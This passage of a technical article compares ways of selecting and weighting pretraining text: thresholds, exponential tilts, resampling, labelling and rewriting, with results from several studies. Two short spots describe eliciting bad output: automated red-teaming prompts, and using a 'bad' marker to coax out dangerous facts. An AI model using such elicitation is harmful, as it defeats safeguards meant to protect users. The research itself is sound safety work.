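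Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, estimating an average accurately by importance sampling takes about exp(KL) samples, which gives some support to the alternative. All these results concern averages, though. Training a language model is a more complicated use of data, so either measure is only a rough guide to how much text a tilt leaves.

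### Ranks and scales

A threshold uses only the ranking of the scores, so squaring every score in the example corpus and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would keep the same documents. A tilt with the same β would give a different mix, because squaring widens the gaps between high scores and narrows those between low ones. Reference articles would rise from 21.6% to 27.8% of the tilted corpus, and abuse from 1.9% to 2.5%.

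A target mean score of 0.70 therefore makes sense only if equal differences in score are equally valuable, so that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9. Few classifiers are guaranteed to have this property, and changing the scale can produce a very different corpus. On the raw score with β = 1, a document scoring 0.99 gets 1.6 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. If the developer first converts each score to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), the same β gives the document scoring 0.99 99 times the weight of the other. The weight is then s / (1 − s), which for a quality classifier is the likelihood ratio that importance sampling uses to reproduce the reference set. Importance sampling is therefore an exponential tilt on the log-odds scale.

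An exponential tilt is also more sensitive to outliers. Suppose a fault in the scorer gave one document in the example a score of 5. The threshold would give it the same weight as any other document that passed, while the tilt would give it about 240,000 times the weight of a reference article.

Scores with a defined unit reduce the problem. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, which of two texts was better in some respect, such as educational value. They then trained a small model to give each text a rating, using a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

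probability that the judge prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

Under this rule, exp(s_B − s_A) equals the odds that the judge prefers B. If the judge would choose B nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and a tilt with β = 1 makes B nine times as likely to be selected as A. With β = 2, a value the team used, B is three times as likely to be selected as A.

The comparisons also gave steadier judgements than grades did. The researchers ranked ten documents by writing style, and the model ranked the same ten. The rank correlation between the two, which equals 1 for identical orders, was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10. Even a consistent scale measures only the judge's preferences, which may not match what helps a model learn.

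### Around the threshold and below it

A threshold is most sensitive to scoring errors at the cut-off. In the example, documents scoring 0.49 and 0.51 would get weights of 0 and 1.43, while the tilt would give them weights that differ by 6%. If an updated classifier moved a document's score by 0.02, its weight under a tilt would barely change.

A tilt has the corresponding weakness that it never excludes anything. Khalifa and colleagues point out that for any β above zero it gives positive probability to every text the original distribution contains, so it can't satisfy a requirement that every text be acceptable. Abuse at 1.9% of a corpus the size of DCLM-Baseline would amount to about 73 billion tokens. Leaving insults in the data may be tolerable, or even help a model recognize them, but leaving in a dangerous fact defeats the purpose of filtering if a capable model could learn it from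 a few pages.

A trained model may not respect an exclusion either. Khalifa and colleagues generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and continued training GPT-2 on most of them, using 500 to test for overfitting. When the loss on those 500 was lowest, only 56% of the model's own texts contained the word, although every training text did. Further training raised the share, but the model began to memorise its examples. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens would have far more examples to learn from, so the gap could be much smaller.

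The two methods also differ in what a developer can undo. A developer who stores the whole corpus with its scores can apply a threshold at any time, but one who has deleted the memoirs can't recover the tilted corpus by reweighting what remains. Importance sampling has the same restriction, since it can reproduce a target distribution only if the source contains everything the target contains.

### Weighting the loss and resampling the documents

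Once the weights are fixed, a developer can apply them in two main ways. Reward-weighted regression trains on every document and multiplies each document's loss by its weight. Resampling draws documents in proportion to their weights and trains on them with the usual unweighted loss.

Models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the loss on a few documents, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g(x) be the gradient for document x and w(x) = p_β(x) / p(x) its weight. Both methods give the same average gradient:

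weighting: Σ p(x) · w(x) · g(x) = Σ p_β(x) · g(x)

resampling: Σ p_β(x) · g(x)

Weighting and resampling differ in gradient noise, which depends on the average squared size of the gradients. This average is Σ p(x) · w(x)² · g(x)² for weighting and Σ p_β(x) · g(x)² for resampling. If all documents had gradients of equal size, the average for weighting would be larger by a factor of Σ p(x) · w(x)². In the example corpus that factor is 1.33, the reciprocal of the 75% effective sample size, so weighting would need roughly a third more documents per step to match the noise level of resampling.

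Weighting can make training unstable when the weights are extreme. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) give an example in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, with one parameter and two groups of data. The loss has a good minimum at 1 and a worse one at −1. The good minimum comes from a group that should make up 60% of the data but makes up only 10%, so weighting multiplies that group's loss by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from that group near the good minimum moves the parameter by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times its distance from the minimum, so it lands twice as far away on the other side. In their simulation, weighted training that started near the good minimum soon ended up at the worse one, while resampled training stayed near the good one.

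In this example, the stability conditions imply that weighting stays near the good minimum only at learning rates up to 1/3, while resampling does so at rates up to 2. The effect would be milder in language model training, because each step averages over many documents and the largest weight in the tilted corpus is 2.16, compared with 6 in the example.

Weighting also wastes compute, since the program processes each document in full whatever its weight. A weighted run on the example corpus would use a tenth of its compute on abuse that has 1.9% of the influence. Resampling avoids this, but over the length of one pass it would use each reference article 2.16 times on average, and a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text. Which drawback matters more depends on whether compute or text is scarcer.

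If text is plentiful, a developer can produce exactly the tilted mixture without repeating or reweighting documents, by keeping every reference article and keeping other documents with probability exp((s − 0.9) / β). In the example, this would keep 74% of news, 40% of forum talk, 22% of memoirs and 9% of abuse. In total it would keep 46% of the corpus, while the threshold kept 70% and reached the same mean score.

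Wettig and colleagues also sample without repetition, drawing 30 billion tokens from 260 billion with a procedure based on the Gumbel-Max trick. As *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) explains, the trick adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each item's weight and picks the item with the largest total, which makes the chance of picking an item exactly proportional to its weight. Taking the k largest totals instead gives a sample of k different documents. Soft weighting therefore becomes a hard cut-off on a noisy score. As β approaches zero, the noise stops affecting the selection and the procedure keeps the k highest-scoring documents. Because no document can appear twice, the sample only approximates the tilted distribution, and the approximation worsens as the sample includes more of the corpus.

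### GPT-3's random threshold

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which Gao copied, also deleted documents at random. It kept a document with score s only if a Pareto random number u exceeded 1 − s, which is equivalent to giving each document its own random threshold of 1 − u.

The documentation of NumPy, the Python library that supplied the random numbers, gives the probability density of the draw as α / (1 + u)^(α + 1) for u ≥ 0. Integrating it from 1 − s upwards gives the chance that the document survives:

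P(u > 1 − s) = (1 + 1 − s)^(−α) = (2 − s)^(−α)

Since (2 − s)^(−α) = exp(−α · ln(2 − s)), the rule is an exponential tilt with reward −ln(2 − s) and β = 1/α.

The derivation depends on which Pareto distribution the program used. According to NumPy's documentation, draws from the function it used start at 0, whereas draws from the standard classical Pareto distribution start at 1. With the classical version, u would always be at least 1 and practically every document would pass. A document with the lowest score, 0, passes with probability 2^(−α), so the rule can discard at most 50% of a corpus at α = 1 and 75% at α = 2. Gao's replication supports the formula, as it discarded 41% and 64%, within those limits.

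OpenAI set α to 9, so a document with a score of 1 is 2⁹ = 512 times as likely to be kept as one with a score of 0. The table compares this rule with a tilt on the raw score that also favors a score of 1 over a score of 0 by a factor of 512.

| Score | Chance of survival, GPT-3's rule | Chance of survival, tilt on the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 29% |
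| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-3's rule is harsher on mid-scoring documents than the plain tilt, because its reward, −ln(2 − s), rises twice as steeply at a score of 1 as at 0. It is also stricter near the top. Half of its random thresholds lie above 0.92, but it has no cut-off because a few are low enough to admit almost any document.

The rule with α = 9 would keep about 10% of the documents in the example corpus. The kept documents would be 41% reference articles, 37% news, 19% forum talk, 3% memoirs and 0.3% abuse, with a mean score of 0.79 and a divergence of 0.60 nats from the original corpus. A hard threshold that kept 10% would leave only reference articles, with a mean score of 0.90 and a divergence of 2.30 nats.

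## Which works better in experiments: removing, weighting or labelling text?

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared removing, weighting and labelling text on three tasks. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 and very small by today's standards, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The first task used Detoxify to score every sentence in a sample of the Pile for toxicity. The second used a program called Scrubadub to count names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal details per character of text. The third used a checker to count violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, in Python code.

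### Five ways to use a score

The researchers trained one model per task in the ordinary way and others with five methods that use the scores.

| Method | What happens to a toxic sentence |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The whole document goes if its sentences score too low on average |
| Conditional training | The sentence stays, with a marker for "bad" in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to give the sentence's tokens less probability |
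| Reward-weighted regression | The sentence counts for less in the loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Each token counts for less if the sentence scores worse than the model had predicted at that point |

Conditional training marks each sentence or line as "good" if it scores above the threshold and "bad" otherwise. Leaving a random 1% of sentences unmarked slightly improved the model's general ability. When the trained model writes, it starts from the "good" marker and is prevented from producing the "bad" one.

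To measure behaviour, they generated 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with the tool that had scored the training data. To measure general ability, they estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, using OpenAI's Codex in place of GPT-3 for the Python models.

On toxicity, conditional training lowered the average score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. It also had the best behaviour score on personal data. Filtering came second on those two tasks and first on Python style, but on personal data and Python it moved the model further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other method did. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks. Both weighting methods improved behaviour only slightly. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both behaviour and closeness to GPT-3 or Codex in any of the three tasks.

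Divergence from GPT-3 is an imperfect measure of ability, and Korbak and colleagues point out that it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. In their Python experiments, filtering led to the largest divergence from Codex, yet it was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary training on a set of programming problems, given 100 attempts per problem. A model that has learned to write tidier code than Codex will diverge from it without being a worse programmer.

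The researchers also had another language model search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would draw out bad behaviour. For toxicity and personal data, the prompts it found were much less effective on average against the conditionally trained models than against the ordinary ones. The most effective toxicity prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. For personal data, however, the most effective prompt drew a higher score from the conditionally trained model, at 0.058 compared with 0.036. The personal data prompts that worked best against the conditionally trained model were lists of email addresses.

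Using the scores from the start of training helped. A model that used conditional training throughout reached a personal-data score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best model that trained in the ordinary way for the first half and used the scores only in the second.

### Why labelling resembles filtering

Suppose each document is marked "good" if it scores at least t and "bad" otherwise. The documents marked "good" follow the filtered distribution, so a perfect model would write the same text after the "good" marker as a perfect model trained only on filtered text. Real, imperfect models can differ because the labelled model also trains on the rejected text, from which it can learn grammar, facts and what abuse looks like. The filtered model has to repeat the remaining text to get the same amount of training.

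Markers can also be applied to individual sentences. If a forum thread contains an insult followed by a calm reply, a document filter may remove both. Sentence markers keep the thread, with "bad" before the insult and "good" before the reply, so the model is trained on acceptable text that follows unacceptable text. Document filtering removes many such examples, so a model trained on the filtered data has fewer examples of how to continue after an abusive message.

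*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Nvidia, compares two other kinds of label. One adds the raw toxicity score to a training sample, and the other adds an instruction that indicates how toxic the sample is. The instructions worked better, reducing the probability of toxic output by up to 61% while keeping accuracy on five language tasks and improving scores on four bias-detection tests by 1.3%. The toxicity filters of 2023 also reduced toxic output, but they made models worse at recognising bias.

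Labelling a whole corpus requires a score for every sentence, but labelling part of it may be enough. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 team got good results for toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

Labelling can't keep a dangerous fact out of a model, because the model still trains on the text that states the fact. Anyone who has the parameters can start a prompt with the "bad" marker to try to elicit it.

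### Was the soft weighting strong enough to matter?

The settings used for reward-weighted regression explain much of its poor results, so those results are weaker evidence against soft weighting than they seem. On toxicity, the reward was minus Detoxify's probability that a sentence was toxic, so it lay between −1 and 0. With β = 1, the weights exp(reward / β) lay between 0.37 and 1, so even the most toxic sentence in the corpus counted more than a third as much as a harmless one.

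This limits how far the method could reduce toxicity, even with perfect training. After any given opening, every sentence keeps at least 0.37 times its original probability. The ordinary model's average toxicity of 0.0141 could therefore fall only to about 0.0052, nearly five times the score that conditional training reached. This floor is approximate because the researchers generated text with settings that favour likely words. A thirteenfold reduction in the probability of a sentence with a toxicity of 1 would require a β of about 0.4 or lower.

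The weights were even closer to 1 on the other tasks, where β was 10. A 100-character sentence with one personal detail has a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999. A 40-character line of code with one style violation has a weight of about 0.998. Reward-weighted regression with such weights is practically ordinary training, so one could expect only a slight improvement.

Filtering, by contrast, was strict. For toxicity, the researchers set the cut-off at an average score of 0.00078 per sentence. One sentence with a toxicity of 1 would push a document over that limit unless the document had nearly 1,300 sentences, and most had far fewer, since they averaged about 1,700 tokens. The experiment therefore compared strict filtering of whole documents with weak weighting of sentences, so it doesn't show which works better at equal strength.

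The number of examples processed per training step is also a simpler explanation than weighting for the models' general ability. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test. The last column gives this number for each toxicity model. All the personal-data models used 64 examples per step.

| Method | GLUE, personal-data models | GLUE, toxicity models | Examples per step, toxicity models |
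|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.4 | 71.0 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood training | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 72.7 | 66.0 | 1,024 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 70.1 | 58.2 | 1,024 |

A network with random parameters that learned only from the GLUE training examples scored 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had apparently learned little from pretraining. Every model processed the same number of tokens, so the toxicity model, with 1,024 examples per step, took a sixteenth as many steps as it would have with 64. If each example held 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can read at once, it took about 3,200 steps instead of 51,000. On personal data, reward-weighted regression used 64 examples per step and came within two points of ordinary training, and its own repeated runs varied by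 about that much.

The weights didn't require such large steps. Weights between 0.37 and 1 cannot reduce the effective sample size below 79% of the corpus, and with few toxic sentences the reduction would be about 1%. The researchers chose the number of examples separately for each method, by training loss, and then chose β by the behaviour of the model's text and its divergence from GPT-3. Stronger weighting may have done worse in their trials, but their published comparison of settings varies only the thresholds for filtering and conditional training.

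### Sampling by quality rating

In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues compared a threshold with an exponential tilt, selecting for quality instead of toxicity. For each training run, they selected 30 billion of the 260 billion tokens they had rated, using one of four criteria. For each criterion, they tried taking only the highest-rated documents and sampling documents in proportion to exp(rating / β), with ratings rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table shows their results for β = 2 with 1.3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is averaged over ten tasks, and perplexity is measured on held-out text not selected by rating.

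| Criterion | Accuracy, top-rated only | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity, top-rated only | Perplexity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% | 11.54 | 8.93 |
| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% | 10.53 | 8.90 |

A model trained on 30 billion randomly chosen tokens had an accuracy of 44.9% and a perplexity of 8.96. Sampling beat random selection on both measures for all four criteria, though the margin for writing style was tiny. The threshold beat random selection on accuracy for only two criteria and gave worse perplexity for all four. The perplexity was worse partly because it was measured on unselected text, which a model trained on any narrow set predicts less well.

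For educational value, the sampled text and the top-rated text have equal averages but differ on individual tasks. The sampled text improved results on all ten tasks. The top-rated text did better on reading comprehension (54.7% against 53.3%) but worse than random text on questions about world knowledge (14.4% against 14.9%). For every criterion, the top-rated text did worse than random text on at least one task.

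Sampling by educational value worked about as well as training on 50% more random text, which gave an accuracy of 46.8%. Rating the corpus took 520 GPU-hours and training one model took about 200, so the ratings only save compute if developers reuse them or train larger models. The same study found that importance sampling towards Wikipedia (42.9%) and towards books (43.8%) did worse than random selection.

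Some of the smaller differences may be chance. In a side experiment, the researchers trained two models on the same random text, one starting with the text that required the least expertise and the other with the text that required the most. Both beat a shuffled order, by 0.6 and 0.5 points. Because opposite orders helped about equally, gaps of about half a point probably don't mean much. By that standard, the threshold clearly lost for writing style and required expertise, and the other two criteria are close to a tie.

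This comparison again set a strong cut against a weak tilt, but here the weak tilt did better. If the ratings are roughly normal, keeping the top 11.5% of the text raises the average rating by about 1.7 standard deviations and moves the corpus 2.2 nats from the original. Sampling with β = 2 raises the average by at most 0.5 standard deviations and moves the corpus about 0.13 nats. Dropping only the worst 30% of documents and sampling at random from the rest would also raise the average by 0.5 standard deviations. The published runs didn't test this, so sampling may have done better because it was milder, not because its weights were smooth.

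Sampling also changes the mix of subjects, though less than a strict cut. When Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of the personal and business websites in the AboutMe collection by educational value, they kept 16% of the pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. Taking the top-rated tenth instead made these gaps much larger.

### Repeating good documents

Another way to give a document more weight is to include several copies of it. Fang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 138 billion tokens. They removed near-duplicates, then used each document's score to decide how many copies to include. Including one copy of each document above a threshold and none of the rest is ordinary filtering, while including more copies as the score rises is a form of soft weighting.

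One set of tests used all 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, where good text was plentiful. Another used a sample of 280 billion tokens that kept the corpus's many duplicates. The figures are averages over 22 tasks.

| Selection rule | Plentiful text | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by score | 44.4 | 34.1 |
| As many different top documents as possible | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Four or five copies of fewer top documents | 44.6 | 40.4 |
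| More copies for higher scores, up to four or five | 46.0 | 41.2 |

When text was plentiful, the plain threshold matched soft weighting on the average score and beat it on MMLU, 46.0% to 44.2%. When text was scarce, even the most varied selection had to use each document about three times, and soft weighting did slightly better on both. Its lead on the average score was 0.8 points, from what appear to be single runs. The result still fits the theory, because another copy of an excellent document can help more than the first copy of a poor one, until repetition stops helping.

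Much of the gain in the scarce setting came from removing duplicates, not from weighting. The unselected sample kept whole groups of near-identical documents, and every rule in the table that removed the duplicates first gained more than six points. In the plentiful setting, the ranking method also mattered. Each document's score was the worse of its two ranks, one from the quality classifier and one from the number of near-copies it had on the web. Ranking by the number of copies alone gave 41.7, below random selection.

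### Rewriting and labelling together

*Safety Pretraining* describes an attempt to train a model that refuses harmful requests. Training only on the safest text raised compliance with such requests, while adding rewritten text, refusals and moral essays lowered it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues then labelled only the passages that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. They inserted a warning marker at random positions in each one, amounting to 5% of its length.

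The markers also help when the model generates text. At each step, the program takes several possible continuations, discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the marker, and keeps the most likely of the rest. The model thus acts as its own classifier, whereas methods such as FUDGE must train a separate predictor.

After further training on school mathematics, the model trained with the complete recipe complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text. A test immediately after safety training would have shown no difference, because every version then refused nearly all harmful requests. Before any safety training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

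Maini and colleagues also tried adding the markers only in the later training stage, after ordinary pretraining. Compliance was then about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model with markers from the start, and they conclude that labels have to be present from the start. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of early labels. The 8% matches the result for the complete recipe, so that model had presumably also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral essays, which the other model lacked. Those additions alone had brought compliance down to 20.0%. The paper doesn't report a model trained on unfiltered text with only the markers added, which would be needed to compare labelling with removal.

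General ability barely changed. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 42.8% for unfiltered text, 42.7% for the safest text alone, 43.5% with rewritten text added, and 42.9% with refusals and essays added as well. This was a lenient test because the models were weak. None scored above 29% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Most of the work in the method is producing the text. A language model had to write about 100 billion tokens of rewritten material, and the developers had to check which harmful pages were suitable.

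### Newer tests of removal

Recent work has compared finer and coarser forms of removal more often than it has compared removal with weighting. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, token filtering was better than document filtering at removing medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. When the largest models answered common health questions in their own words, the answers from those trained with token filtering were about a tenth as likely to be correct, and about a quarter as relevant and coherent, as those of the unfiltered model. Document filtering had a weaker effect. Neither method made answers to ordinary requests much worse.

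Masking, one of the two token methods, is between removal and weighting because it gives flagged tokens zero weight in the loss but leaves them in the input. Reward-weighted regression with a very small β would treat low-scoring sentences in nearly the same way.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a larger experiment on filtering for quality, in which several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 were trained on 172 billion tokens from three web corpora. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample. They also beat models trained on text chosen with FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as graders. Neither comparison tests whether the kept documents should have equal weight.

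The value of removal also depends on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large models with enough training did better on an unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, which favours methods that keep the text. The experiments on weighting and labelling described here used models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether their advantage over removal grows with size.

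### What each method keeps and costs

The entries in the last column come from different models, corpora and tests, so wins in different rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What it keeps | What it costs | Where it has won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | Documents above the threshold, with equal weight | Facts and subjects that only the removed text covered, and more repetition of the rest | Python style in the tests by Korbak and colleagues; keeping specialist knowledge out of a model |
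| Removing or masking tokens | Everything except the flagged tokens | A classifier for every token, and broken sentences if tokens are cut out | Removing medical ability with less damage to biology |
| Weighting the loss | All text, with less influence for poor text | Compute spent on text that hardly counts, and instability if weights are extreme | No clear win, but the tests used weak weights |
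| Sampling by rating | A mixture that leans towards highly rated text | Rating the corpus, choosing β, and some poor text in the mixture | More even results across tasks than a strict cut, for Wettig and colleagues |
| Repeating good documents | More copies of the best documents | Memorisation if copies are too many | A small lead when good text was scarce, for Fang and colleagues |
| Labelling | All text, with good and bad parts marked | A score for every sentence, and a model that can still produce the bad text | Toxicity and personal data in the tests by Korbak and colleagues |
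| Rewriting | Much of the information in harmful text, in a safer form | A language model's work on every rewritten page, and possible errors | Refusal of harmful requests after further training, for Maini and colleagues |
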